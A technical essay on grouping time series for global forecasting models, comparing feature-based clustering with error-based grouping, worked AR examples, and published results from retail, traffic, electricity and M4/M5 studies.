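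Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives practical reasons why the winning M4 entry did not use features. Many of the series were short, and it is hard to design features that summarise series of any length well. Smyl learned of *tsfeatures* only after the competition. The networks received one piece of outside information, the label for each series' domain, such as finance or demography.

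### Clustering what the first model missed

Ren and Wu still use features, but apply them after fitting a model. They train one network on all the series and calculate its residuals, the differences between the actual values and the forecasts. If the network has learned everything it can about a product, the residuals should look like noise, but they still contain a pattern if, for example, it forecasts too low every December.

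To find such patterns, Ren and Wu use the Ljung-Box test to check whether the autocorrelations in each product's residuals are larger than chance would explain. If they are not, the series keeps its original forecasts. For the remaining series, they try two corrections. One fits a separate ARIMA model to each series' residuals. The other computes features of the residuals, clusters the series by those features with k-means, and gives each cluster its own copy of the network. They freeze all but the last layer of each copy and train an extra layer on the cluster's series. Each copy thus keeps what the network learned from the full collection, and only a few new parameters have to be fitted to a small cluster.

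They call the share of series that fail the test the level of heterogeneity. With an LSTM, it ranged from 9% for M3's "micro" series to 77% for its demographic series. The name is a little misleading, because series can fail the test without differing from one another. If all 1,000 products followed the same rule with 13 lags and the analyst fitted a model with 12, every product's residuals could contain a pattern, and a single model with 13 lags would remove it from all of them. The test also detects weak patterns more easily in long series.

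They tested the corrections on four monthly datasets, forecasting one month ahead.

| Mean sMAPE (%) | One LSTM | LSTM per feature cluster | LSTM plus residual clusters | LSTM plus local ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism | 16.7 | 18.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| M3 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| CIF2016 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Hospital patients | 16.9 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 16.9 |

Residual clusters clearly beat the single network on CIF2016, cutting the error by about an eighth, but that dataset is small and mostly artificial. They made little difference on the other three datasets. Correcting each CIF2016 series separately worked even better, so sharing the correction within a cluster may not have been necessary.

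Residual clusters compare more favourably with ordinary feature clusters. Ren and Wu split M3 into five parts by subject, making eight datasets in all, and residual clusters had the lower error on seven. The exception was M3's micro series, which are numerous and hard to forecast, so ordinary feature clusters still have the lowest mean error for M3 as a whole. Over the eight datasets, the advantage of residual clusters is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.094).

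Two other ways of combining a shared first model with residual clusters gave nearly the same errors, so the shared first stage seems to matter more than how the analyst adds the correction. On the tourism data, training a separate network for each feature cluster raised the error by 11%, and keeping the full pool avoided that increase. The first-stage networks were small, with at most 1,993 parameters, so a larger single network might have captured some of the same patterns.

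### Different groups for different models in Alberta

If the best grouping depends on the model, two kinds of model should do best with different groupings of the same data. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, by Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung, tests this on hourly electricity use in 42 areas of Alberta. Some areas are cities with strong daily cycles, and others have oil and gas operations that run around the clock. The study fits and tunes the models on data from 2011 to 2022, then forecasts each hour of 2023 one hour ahead.

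Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. XGBoost and LightGBM combine many decision trees, each of which forecasts with averages of past values. A linear model can forecast a load higher than any in its training data, but these tree models generally can't. Pooling should therefore help the trees by training them on a wider range of conditions, but it makes the linear model use the same coefficients for a city and an oil field.

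Ahmadi and colleagues designed a grouping method for each. For the linear model, they fit a local model to every area and cluster the areas by their coefficients. For the trees, they cluster individual hours instead of areas. They first train one global model and measure how important each input is to it, and then calculate the distance between hours $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{r}\theta_r\,(x_{ir}-x_{jr})^2},$$

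where $x_{ir}$ is the value of input $r$ and $\theta_r$ is its importance. If last hour's load matters far more than wind speed, two hours with similar recent loads end up close together even if one was windy. A winter evening and a summer night in the same area can go to different models. Neither method uses forecast errors directly, but both need a fitted model to form the groups.

| Mean error (% of each area's maximum) | Ridge | XGBoost | LightGBM |
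|---|---|---|---|
| Local models | 2.14 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| One pool | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Areas grouped by coefficients | 2.15 | 2.26 | 2.27 |
| Hours grouped by weighted inputs | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.22 |

For the tree models, the "coefficients" in the third row measure each input's importance. As predicted, pooling helped the trees and slightly hurt the linear model. Among the groupings, the linear model did best with areas and the trees did best with hours. The pattern is consistent, but the gains over one pool are only about 2%, and they come from a single test year with no significance test. The two tree models are also too similar to count as much separate confirmation. The choice of model mattered more, since local ridge regression beat every version of the trees.

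Grouping had a larger effect on forecasts of each area's annual peak. With ridge regression, the average error was 2.47% for local models, 2.12% for one pool and 1.75% for areas grouped by coefficients. Peaks matter a great deal to grid operators, but each area has only one a year, so these averages are based on 42 values.

The retailer probably couldn't use the coefficient method, which needs long series to estimate local coefficients well. The Alberta data has more than 100,000 hourly values per area, which is enough. In López-Oriona and colleagues' simulations with four lags, clustering on local coefficients and clustering by forecast error both scored 0.88 when each series had 400 values. With 50 values, local coefficients scored 0.33 and forecast error scored 0.99.

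### Expert routing inside one network

Grouping hours instead of areas means that one series can use several models. In one of Smyl's examples, one network was best at the first step of a series, another at the next two and a third at the rest. A product's best model can also change when a competitor closes, but a fixed grouping keeps the product with its old model until someone clusters the data again.

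A mixture of experts makes the choice inside a single network. Some of its layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each piece of input. If the router uses the two best experts, the output of the layer is

$$y(x)=\sum_{i\in\text{top 2}}g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight from the router. Training adjusts the experts to reduce the forecast error and usually adjusts the router too, so nobody needs to choose features or assign series to groups. The other layers still learn from all the data.

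Salesforce's Moirai-MoE (2024) applies this to a pretrained forecasting model. The original Moirai had separate input and output layers for different frequencies, so it grouped series by label inside the network. Its developers later judged frequency a poor guide, since an hourly and a daily series can have the same pattern while two hourly series can differ. Moirai-MoE uses one set of input and output layers for all series and routes each patch separately, so two patches of the same series can use different experts.

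This design still uses clustering. Moirai-MoE's router compares each patch with cluster centres, which its developers found by running k-means on the internal representations of a trained Moirai. These representations are a kind of feature, but Moirai learned them while reducing its forecast errors, and they are hard to explain to a manager, unlike strength of trend.

Moirai-MoE had lower errors than the original Moirai in its developers' tests, but Salesforce returned to an ordinary network without experts for Moirai 2.0 (2025).

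## Do the features describe what a pooled model has to learn?

Error-based methods find groups by trying models on the series, whereas an analyst who groups by features infers from a few summary numbers which series can share a model. The feature-based groups are therefore only as good as the information in those numbers.

A feature can indicate how hard a series is to forecast, which is how forecasters usually interpret spectral entropy. It can indicate which method will work best, such as exponential smoothing with or without a trend. Or it can indicate the forecasting function, the rule that turns a product's recent sales into the best available forecast. Pooling makes series share this function, so only information about it justifies putting two series in the same pool.

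In real collections these properties often go together. Two products in steady growth may both be easy to forecast, suit the same method and follow nearly the same rule. But two series can share one of these properties without sharing the others, and a few small examples show how much this can matter.

### Equal entropy, opposite forecasts

In a first-order autoregression, each value is a fixed multiple of the last one plus noise:

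$$y_t=\phi\,y_{t-1}+e_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the distance from the series' average and the noise $e_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.8 for half the retailer's products and −0.8 for the other half. After a month 100 units above normal, the best forecast is 80 above normal for a product of the first kind and 80 below for one of the second. Sales of the second kind zigzag, as they might if customers stock up one month and stay away the next.

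Spectral entropy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of series. Most of the variance is at low frequencies when $\phi$ is 0.8 and at high frequencies when it is −0.8, and the two spectra are mirror images. Entropy depends on how unevenly the variance is spread across frequencies, not on which frequencies have the most. With ten years of monthly data, both kinds have an entropy of about 0.75. The equal values are a fair description of how hard the series are to forecast, since the best forecast for either kind has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$.

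But a pool of the two kinds does badly with a simple model. If the kinds are equally common and equally noisy, a linear model with one lag estimates a multiplier of 0, halfway between 0.8 and −0.8. It then forecasts the average every month, and its squared error is the whole variance of the series:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-0.8^2}=2.78\,\sigma^2.$$

Separate models would get this down to $\sigma^2$.

Adding a second lag recovers nearly two thirds of the loss. Over two months the multiplier is 0.64 for both kinds, because 0.8 and −0.8 have the same square. The pooled linear model therefore puts a weight of 0.64 on the month before last and zero on last month. Its error is then $1.64\sigma^2$, and further lags don't reduce it.

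The two kinds share a forecasting function if the retailer only needs forecasts two months ahead. After a month 100 units above normal, the same arithmetic gives a best forecast of 64 above normal two months later for both kinds, so pooling them doesn't make the forecasts less accurate. Whether series should be pooled can therefore depend on the horizon, but their features are the same for every horizon.

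A flexible model can do better by working out which kind of product it is forecasting. It could multiply each month's deviation by the next month's and add up the products over its input window. Call the total $S$. It is usually positive when $\phi$ is 0.8 and negative when $\phi$ is −0.8. If the noise is Gaussian, the best forecast from a single pooled model is

$$\hat y_{t+1}=0.8\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{0.8\,S}{\sigma^2}\right)y_t.$$

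The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, so the multiplier stays between −0.8 and 0.8 and approaches one of these limits as evidence accumulates. With twelve months of input, $S$ averages about $24\sigma^2$ or $-24\sigma^2$, and the multiplier is almost always close to one of its limits. A neural network can learn to approximate this formula, and would then gain very little from having the products sorted beforehand.

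The simulations in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) also support this. On mixed collections, complex nonlinear global models did well against simple linear ones, and local models were competitive mainly with the linear ones. Giving the global models information about known clusters in the data could improve them further, so the complex models had not always learned the groups from the data.

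### What the first autocorrelation misses

The first autocorrelation, which equals $\phi$, would easily separate these products, and so would the number of crossing points. Over ten years, a product with a multiplier of 0.8 crosses its median about 24 times, and one with a multiplier of −0.8 crosses it about 95 times. Clustering on the usual 18 features therefore has a decent chance of splitting the two kinds, although the features on which they don't differ add noise to the distances.

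But the first autocorrelation describes only part of the function once a model uses more than one lag. Suppose the best forecast is 0.5 times last month's deviation for garden chairs, and 0.8 times last month's deviation minus 0.6 times the previous month's for notebooks. Both products have a first autocorrelation of 0.5. If sales were normal last month and 100 units above normal the month before, the best forecast is normal sales for chairs and 60 units below normal for notebooks. If every series is scaled to the same variance and there are equal numbers of each kind, a pooled linear model with two lags has a squared error 11% higher than separate models for chairs and notebooks.

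For a linear model there is an exact answer to what the features should be. On standardised series, the best weights $b_1,\dots,b_p$ for a model with $p$ lags solve the Yule-Walker equations,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_j\,\rho(i-j)=\rho(i),\qquad i=1,\dots,p,$$

where $\rho(i)$ is the autocorrelation at lag $i$. The first $p$ autocorrelations therefore determine the function completely, and two series that agree on all of them need the same linear model, whatever their trend strength or entropy. An analyst with a twelve-lag model could cluster on twelve autocorrelations. With only 36 months per product, however, the estimates would be so noisy that many products would land in the wrong group. A neural network's best function also depends on nonlinear patterns that autocorrelations don't measure.

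### Products that differ only in level and spread

The opposite mistake is to separate series that could share a function. Suppose printer paper sells 10,000 units a month on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and a rare ink sells 50 with a standard deviation of 5. For both products, 60% of an unusual month's deviation carries over to the next month. On the raw sales, the two forecasting functions look different:

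$$\hat Y_{t+1}=4{,}000+0.6\,Y_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat Y_{t+1}=20+0.6\,Y_t.$$

If the analyst first subtracts each product's average and divides by its standard deviation, the functions for paper and ink both become 0.6 times last month's value. Paper and ink have very different means and variances in their raw sales, so clustering on those features would put the two products in separate groups, and each group's model would have to learn the same 0.6 from less data.

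The size of this loss depends on the model. As a rule of thumb, estimating $p$ parameters from $n$ independent examples adds about $p/n$ of the noise variance to a linear model's squared error. With 13 parameters, that is 0.05% for the retailer's full pool of 24,000 examples and 0.5% for ten equal groups. With 449 parameters, the same rule gives 2% and 19%, although it is only a rough guide for a neural network. An unnecessary split therefore adds very little error to a small linear model, but pooling series with opposite functions can add a great deal. A flexible network is more likely to handle the mixed pool, but an unnecessary split can increase its error more.

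*Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* found that it made little difference to global models whether the data came as one long series or as many shorter ones. We'd expect this when every series follows the same function, because then only the total amount of data matters.

Level and spread do sometimes matter, though. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* forms its feature-based groups from means and standard deviations alone. The data are traffic speeds from 325 sensors around San Francisco Bay, with each of 180 days treated as one series. With seven groups, the squared error five minutes ahead was 10.6% lower than with one pool. Each sensor's data was rescaled across all the days together, so slow days still had lower values in the model's input. Traffic may well follow a different rule on congested days than on clear ones.

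Most of this gain doesn't seem to come from the features. Seven random groups reduced the error by 8.3%, and with two, three or four groups, random grouping did better than feature-based grouping. Seven groups formed by validation error reduced it by 18.1%, so the days differed in useful ways that the means and standard deviations mostly didn't capture. A safeguard also improved the feature-based result by using the pooled model for any group that did worse than the pool on validation data. With seven groups, this applied to 37% of the days.

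### What preprocessing leaves behind

A feature is useful for grouping only if it describes the data as the model receives them. Common preparation steps, including those that Bandara and colleagues used, make some of the features irrelevant.

| Step | Features that mostly lose their relevance | What can still differ between products |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising each series | Mean, variance | How far an unusual month carries over |
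| Subtracting an estimated seasonal pattern | Strength of seasonality, peak, trough | Seasonal changes that the estimate missed |
| Subtracting the latest trend value in each window | Mean | Slope of the trend |

Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, consider the mean probably worthless for choosing a forecasting method, even when the series are stationary. A random walk has no fixed level to return to, so its mean isn't meaningful without an assumption about where the series started.

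Seasonality is harder to dismiss, because deseasonalising is rarely perfect. If a product's December peak grows from year to year but the estimated pattern stays fixed, some of the peak remains in the training data. The network has to learn that remainder, and products with strong seasonality may have more of it. But the original strength of seasonality is a poor measure of what is left. An analyst could measure it better by recomputing the feature on the deseasonalised series, or by computing that series' autocorrelation at lag 12.

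Deseasonalising can also create patterns. Subtracting the average for each calendar month from 36 months of pure noise makes the three Januaries add up to zero, so if one is high, the other two must be low on average. The correlation between one January and the next becomes −0.5, and a pooled model with 12 lags would learn to forecast a low value a year after a high one. With ten years of data the correlation is only −0.11, so what the model learns from a product depends partly on the length of its history, which isn't one of the 18 features.

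This pattern also disappears when the model forecasts future sales, because next January's sales were not part of the average. The solution is to estimate the seasonal pattern for each training example from earlier months only, or to let the model handle seasonality itself; grouping the products would not help.

Strength of seasonality can still help the analyst decide whether to deseasonalise a product's series. This is a choice of method, and features have worked best for choosing methods.

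### Features that predict which method will work

Much of the evidence that features are useful in forecasting comes from meta-learning, in which one model learns how to choose or combine other forecasting methods. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, the runner-up in the M4 competition. It combines nine standard methods, including the naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, and gives them different weights for different series.

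To train it, the analyst holds back the end of each series, forecasts those months with all nine methods and records the errors. She also computes 42 features from the earlier part of the series. XGBoost, the tree-based method from the Alberta study, then learns to turn the features into a score $s_m$ for each method. The scores become weights that are positive and add up to 1:

$$w_m=\frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{j=1}^{9}e^{s_j}}.$$

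Training adjusts the scores so that methods with low errors on similar series get more weight. For a new product, the analyst computes the features, gets the weights and takes the weighted average of the nine forecasts. If three methods forecast 110, 100 and 90 units with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other six have zero weight, the combined forecast is 103 units.

*Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (Ankile and Krange, 2022) reports that FFORMA's error was 14% below that of a plain average of its nine methods, measured by the competition's overall score, which combines sMAPE and MASE. The features probably don't account for all of that improvement. A plain average gives the naive forecast as much weight as ARIMA, so XGBoost could have improved on it without using the features, by giving the weaker methods less weight on every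 series.

*FFORMPP* (2019) uses 37 features of a series to predict how large different methods' forecast errors will be on that series. The analyst can then pick the method with the lowest predicted error or combine several methods.

Combining methods is probably safer, since Ankile and Krange report that FFORMA's averaging was significantly more accurate than picking the single best method. Features may therefore be more useful for ruling out unsuitable methods than for identifying the best one, although averaging also helps because the methods' errors partly cancel out.

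Ankile and Krange calculated that, with hindsight, the best weights for FFORMA's nine methods would have reduced its MASE by 39%, and the best single method for each series would have reduced it by 32%. Part of the difference is due to chance, but part may reflect information about the series that the standard features leave out.

Two attempts to learn better features suggest that the standard features leave something out. Ankile and Krange trained an LSTM to compress each series and reconstruct it, and used 32 numbers from the compressed version as extra features. These had more predictive power than the standard features, and the two sets worked best together. Their method clearly beat FFORMA, but better features explain only part of the improvement, because they had also increased the number of forecasting methods from nine to 14. *FRANS* (2022) reports higher accuracy after replacing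 FFORMA's 42 features with 16 learned ones. The learned features also work on short series, for which some of the *tsfeatures* calculations fail.

Even features that predicted the best method perfectly might still form poor pools. FFORMA combines local methods, which are fitted separately to each series. In the earlier example, ARIMA suits the products with multipliers of 0.8 and −0.8 equally well, because it can estimate a separate multiplier for each product. A meta-learner is therefore right to give ARIMA the same weight on both, but a pooled one-lag model for the same products still has 2.78 times the squared error it could have had.

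Series that suit different methods can also share a function. Suppose two products follow the same rule, but one has 18 months of data and the other has ten years. A rigid method such as Theta may work better on the short series, because 18 months is too little data to estimate an ARIMA model well. ARIMA may work better on the long one. A pooled model could still use the same function for both, and the short series would benefit more.

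FFORMA also uses features differently from a clustering algorithm. It trains one XGBoost meta-model on the whole collection, and that model learns from forecast errors which features matter. FFORMA's success is therefore better evidence for giving features to a single model as inputs than for splitting the series into groups.

### When a more varied pool forecasts better

Clustering on features assumes that a global model learns better when its series have similar features. Sonnleitner (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring time series heterogeneity for global learning*. Several earlier studies had found that clustering improved accuracy, but it was unclear how the variance of the features within a pool relates to a global model's performance. Sonnleitner measured this relationship for 13 features, using LightGBM. Tighter clusters usually contain fewer series, so the study also measured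 how accuracy changed as the pool grew.

Pooling a fairly small number of series improved accuracy by 8% to 13% over training a separate LightGBM model on each one, and adding more series helped less and less. Greater variance was associated with significantly better forecasts for some features and significantly worse forecasts for others.

This is a problem for k-means, which tries to reduce the variance of every feature. A simple way to write Sonnleitner's finding is

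$$\text{error of a pool}\approx a+\sum_{f}\beta_f\,\text{Var}_f,$$

where $\text{Var}_f$ is the variance of feature $f$ within the pool. K-means on rescaled features behaves as if every $\beta_f$ were the same positive number. If some are negative, making the clusters more compact on those features raises the error. With one coefficient of 0.1 and another of −0.1, for example, reducing both variances by the same amount achieves nothing, and the model still loses training data. López-Oriona and Sun make the general point that an algorithm's objective, such as compactness, may not suit the data it clusters.

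One likely reason why variety can help is that it gives the model a wider range of inputs. If several products follow the same function, their data pin it down better when their recent sales vary more. For a regression with one input $x$, the variance of the estimated multiplier is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\text{Var}(x)}.$$

Doubling the standard deviation of the input helps as much as having four times as many examples. Decision trees benefit further because they generally can't forecast values outside the range of their training data. For models like LightGBM, *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* concludes that splitting the data may be necessary when series differ but reduces accuracy by shrinking the pool.

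A pooled model does worse when the function itself varies between series. By this reasoning, a wide spread in the first autocorrelation should usually be a warning, since it means that unusual months carry over differently from one product to another. A wide spread in level or in the direction of the trend could be harmless or even useful. This would explain why Sonnleitner found effects in both directions, but real features rarely belong clearly to one group or the other. For example, the first autocorrelation also rises with the trend, so a wide spread in it may only mean that the pool contains both growing and stable products.

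The signs that Sonnleitner found may not carry over to other models, such as linear ones, which need less variety than LightGBM. The 8% to 13% gain is measured against local LightGBM models, which are a weak baseline for short series because trees need a lot of data. A retailer who now uses exponential smoothing shouldn't expect the same improvement. The features are also correlated, so an effect attributed to the spread of one may come from the spread of another.

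*The impact of data set similarity and diversity on transfer learning success* (Ehrig, Sonnleitner and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar distinction to pretrained models. It treats the training collection's diversity and its similarity to the new series as separate influences on accuracy. To forecast sales of a retailer's new product, a model may need a few similar products in its training data, but the other products don't have to resemble the new one.

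Before clustering, an analyst could run a test like Sonnleitner's. She would form many random pools of equal size, train a model on each, and check which features' variances are associated with higher errors on held-back data. She could then cluster on those features alone. This would take minutes with a linear model. With a neural network, she would have to train dozens of extra models, and she could use that much computation to group the series by forecast error instead.

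## How many groups, how large and how stable?

After choosing features, an analyst must decide how many groups to form. The usual tools, such as the elbow rule and X-means, use only the features, so they suggest the same number of groups for every forecasting model. But each extra group leaves less data for fitting each model, and some models need far more data than others.

### The best number depends on the model

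Suppose the retailer's products don't fall into two kinds after all, and their multipliers vary evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. If a single pool uses 0.5 for all of them, its squared error is about 7.7% above the noise variance. If the analyst could sort the products perfectly into $K$ equal groups by multiplier, this excess would shrink with the square of $K$. Estimating $p$ parameters for each group from $n$ examples in total adds about $pK/n$, by the earlier rule of thumb. The total excess error is then roughly

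$$\frac{7.7\%}{K^2}+\frac{pK}{n}.$$

With the retailer's 24,000 examples, this gives:

| Groups | Linear model, 13 parameters | Neural network, 449 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 18.8% |

The linear model does best with about seven groups, and the network does best with two. An elbow plot of the multipliers would look the same for both models and suggest two or three groups.

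The formula overstates the benefit of grouping in two ways. A network can partly adapt to each product without groups, which shrinks the first term. And with only 36 months of data, the analyst would have to sort the products by noisy estimates of their multipliers, so about 2 points of the 7.7% would remain however many groups she formed.

The second term gives a minimum group size. Keeping it below 2% requires about 50 examples per parameter, which means 27 products per group for the linear model and about 935, nearly the whole database, for the network.

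### Clear clusters that may not help

Analysts often use the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. For each series, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all series, and values near 1 mean compact, well-separated clusters.

Chung (2024), in *Computational Intelligence Approaches in Forecasting Demand of Essential Medical Products*, calculated this measure for the monthly sales of 2,303 medical products. K-means on 403 features scored highest with two or three clusters, at 0.94, compared with 0.20 for six and 0.05 for 32.

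Those clusters are probably very unequal in size, though. If Chung standardised the features, as the size of the published figures suggests, splitting the products into two clusters still left about 75% of the original sum of squares. Two clusters of equal size with a silhouette of 0.94 would leave about 1%. K-means probably separated a handful of extreme products from the rest. A network trained on that handful would have very little data, and the other group would be almost as mixed as before.

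The elbow plots were no more reliable. For the same products, they suggested two or three clusters when Chung computed the features on the last 6 or 12 months, but five or six with the last 18 or 24 months. Chung sensibly didn't rely on either measure and ran the forecasting experiments with a wide range of cluster numbers, up to about 33.

### Choosing the number on a validation period

The alternative is to try several numbers and compare their forecasts on months that the models have not seen. In *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, the traffic study, Ma and colleagues do this for two to nine groups, with five random starts for each. They choose the combination that minimises

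$$\text{validation loss}+0.05\,\frac{K}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of series, here 180 days of traffic. Each extra group adds 0.00028. Judging by the test errors, the loss itself is around 0.03, so an extra group has to reduce it by about 1% to be worthwhile.

The table shows how much the groups reduced the squared error on the test data, compared with a single pool.

| Groups | By features, 5 minutes ahead | By features, 30 minutes ahead | By validation error, 5 minutes ahead | By validation error, 30 minutes ahead |
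|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 6.0% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 11.5% | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| 7 | 10.6% | 15.0% | 18.1% | 23.8% |
| 9 | 13.1% | 18.5% | 15.2% | 14.4% |

When groups were formed by validation error, seven were selected, which was also the best number on the test data. With feature-based groups, forecasts were still improving at nine, so an analyst who changes the grouping method has to choose the number again. The groups could be small because each day has 288 readings from each of 325 sensors. But with a separate model for every day, the mean absolute error 15 minutes ahead was a third higher than with one pool.

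The gains also vary erratically with the number of groups. Going from seven groups to nine cut the 30-minute gain from 23.8% to 14.4%, though some of that drop is probably due to chance in how the starting groups were chosen. When several group counts have nearly the same validation error, the smallest is safer because it leaves each model more data.

The analyst should choose the number of lags and the number of groups together, because using more lags can partly replace adding groups. López-Oriona and colleagues search over both in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, but they use the test values, so an analyst who copies their search should run it on the validation period instead.

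### When a mixed pool hurts

Real data can't easily show how similarity, series length and model flexibility interact, because they all vary at once. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara therefore generated artificial series in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*. They used five rules:

- In a third-order autoregression, each value is a weighted sum of the last three plus noise.
- In a seasonal autoregression, each value depends on the one 12 months earlier.
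- The chaotic logistic map is a noisy version of the rule with a squared term described earlier.
- A threshold model switches between linear rules when a past value crosses a set level.
- The Mackey-Glass equation, which comes from research on white blood cells, combines the last value with a nonlinear function of an older one.

To vary similarity, they either gave all 100 series in a dataset the same coefficients or gave each series its own. They varied the series length from 18 to 180 values for the first rule, 24 to 240 for the second and 60 to 600 for the third. They also varied the number of short series from 1 to 100. The pooled models included linear regression, feed-forward networks, LSTMs and LightGBM. The results are averages over 1,000 generated datasets for each of the first three rules and 100 for each of the others.

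When all the series shared one rule, pooling helped most with short series. For the first rule with 18 values per series, pooled linear regression with three lags had an sMAPE of 17.7%, compared with 19.5% for local models with three lags and 32.9% for local models with ten. With 180 values, the pooled and local three-lag models had almost the same sMAPE, at 21.1% and 21.2%.

The next table covers the mixed datasets, in which every series had its own coefficients. The local column shows the best local model.

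| Mean sMAPE (%), mixed series | Local | Pooled linear | Pooled LSTM | Pooled LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-order autoregression | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| Seasonal autoregression | 21.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 22.8 |
| Logistic map | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Threshold model | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Mackey-Glass | 10.9 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 9.6 |

With the two linear rules, every pooled model was less accurate than the best local one. On the first rule, pooled linear regression and an LSTM with three lags were both 9% worse. With ten lags, the LSTM was only 5% worse, which supports Montero-Manso and Hyndman's argument for longer memory. These series had 180 or 240 values, enough to fit a simple local model well. When the series were short, pooling was more accurate than the ten-lag local models, even on mixed data.

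With the threshold and Mackey-Glass rules, the pooled LSTM and LightGBM were more accurate than the local models despite the mixing. The local linear models were the wrong kind of model for this data, so part of their higher error was unrelated to pooling. But local models of the correct threshold type did even worse, with an error 13% higher than LightGBM's, because 240 values were too few to fit them.

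Similarity therefore mattered most when the rule was simple and the series were long. The retailer's 36-month series are closer to the short end of this range, which is a reason to be careful about splitting the pool.

These datasets had no groups to find, since every series was different, and Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara left training one model per cluster to future work. They ran one test with real groups, mixing series from four versions of the logistic map and giving the models a label for the version each series followed. The labels cut the LSTM's error by 4%, the feed-forward network's by 2% and LightGBM's by 1%. They didn't help linear regression, probably because a label could only move its forecasts up or down by a fixed amount. The labels were perfect, so groups based on noisy features would presumably help less.

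### Splitting Walmart's sales by store and department

Oliveira and Ramos (2023), in *Investigating the Accuracy of Autoregressive Recurrent Networks*, varied the size of the pool on real retail data. They used DeepAR, an LSTM-based model from Amazon, and the 30,490 product-level series in M5, each with 1,941 days of training data. They grouped the series by Walmart's own hierarchy of states, stores, product categories and departments. They also computed features such as spectral entropy and the share of days with sales, but only to show how varied the collection was.

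| Grouping | Groups | Average series per group | Mean MASE | Average parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1 | 30,490 | 0.572 | 205,000 |
| Category | 3 | 10,163 | 0.566 | 297,000 |
| Department | 7 | 4,356 | 0.559 | 227,000 |
| State and category | 9 | 3,388 | 0.553 | 168,000 |
| State and department | 21 | 1,452 | 0.551 | 131,000 |
| Store and category | 30 | 1,016 | 0.556 | 135,000 |
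| Store and department | 70 | 436 | 0.554 | 156,000 |

The error fell until there were 21 groups and then rose slightly. Oliveira and Ramos explain this as a trade-off, in which series in smaller pools are more alike but each model has less data. The gains are small, at most 3.6% on MASE. On a second measure, which squares the errors, no grouping improved on the single pool by more than 0.3%, and 70 groups did slightly worse than one. All the scores come from one 28-day test period.

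They also expected pools of more similar series to need simpler models. The average number of parameters fell with 21 groups but rose with three category groups. The sizes of individual models also look erratic. The model for food in California had about 45,000 parameters and the one for food in Wisconsin had 556,000, although both sets of stores sell the same products. These sizes came from a search on 28 validation days, so some of the differences are probably noise. The 21 models together had 12 times as many parameters as the single model, so the whole system was more complex.

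The general trade-off should also apply to feature-based groups, but the number 21 won't. Even the 70 smallest pools had about 845,000 daily values each on average, over 20 times as many as the retailer has in total. Sonnleitner's gain of 8% to 13% over local models came from fairly small pools, which suggests that a group can be useful without being huge.

Labels such as a product's department have no estimation error, rarely change and are known before the first sale. Feature-based groups lack these advantages, so labels are the better choice if both give about equally accurate forecasts.

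Comparing errors between groups is also misleading. The food models had a MASE of 0.43 and the hobby models 0.72, but food sells more regularly. To find out whether a group should have its own model, the analyst has to compare that model with the single pooled model on the same products.

### The cost of more models

Storage and computing time can also limit the number of groups. Fontanesi, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Predictive Modeling*, forecast traffic at 7,404 Wi-Fi access points on a university campus for a central controller with little memory. To group the access points, they computed 35 features of their use, such as average traffic on weekday mornings, compressed these with principal component analysis and ran k-means. The silhouette score and a similar index supported five clusters.

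For forecasts ten minutes ahead, training a separate LSTM for each cluster beat the single LSTM on all five clusters. For forecasts an hour ahead, it helped on three clusters and made almost no difference on the two quietest. The controller could therefore use the shared model for quiet access points and keep separate models for the others. The table compares the options by average error. The published error for the single model matches its one-hour results, and the second row is an average of the published one-hour errors.

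| Models on the controller | Storage | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One LSTM for everything | 1 MB | 0.008 |
| One LSTM of the same size per cluster | 5 MB | 0.006 |
| One larger LSTM per cluster | 17.5 MB | 0.004 |
| Shared model plus special models for busy clusters | 5.5 MB | 0.0044 |

The mixed option gets close to the lowest error with about a third of the storage, though the models that Fontanesi and colleagues list for it add up to 6.5 MB, which is still a large saving. But they never trained the larger network on all the data. Clustering with the same network accounts for only about half of the improvement from 0.008 to 0.004, and one larger shared model might have achieved much of the rest with 3.5 MB. The averages also give each cluster equal weight, however many access points it contains.

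Training time matters more when the analyst tests many options. With one model per group, trying every number of groups from one to ten means training 55 models. In the simulations by Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, LightGBM took 10 seconds on one dataset, while an LSTM took three hours.

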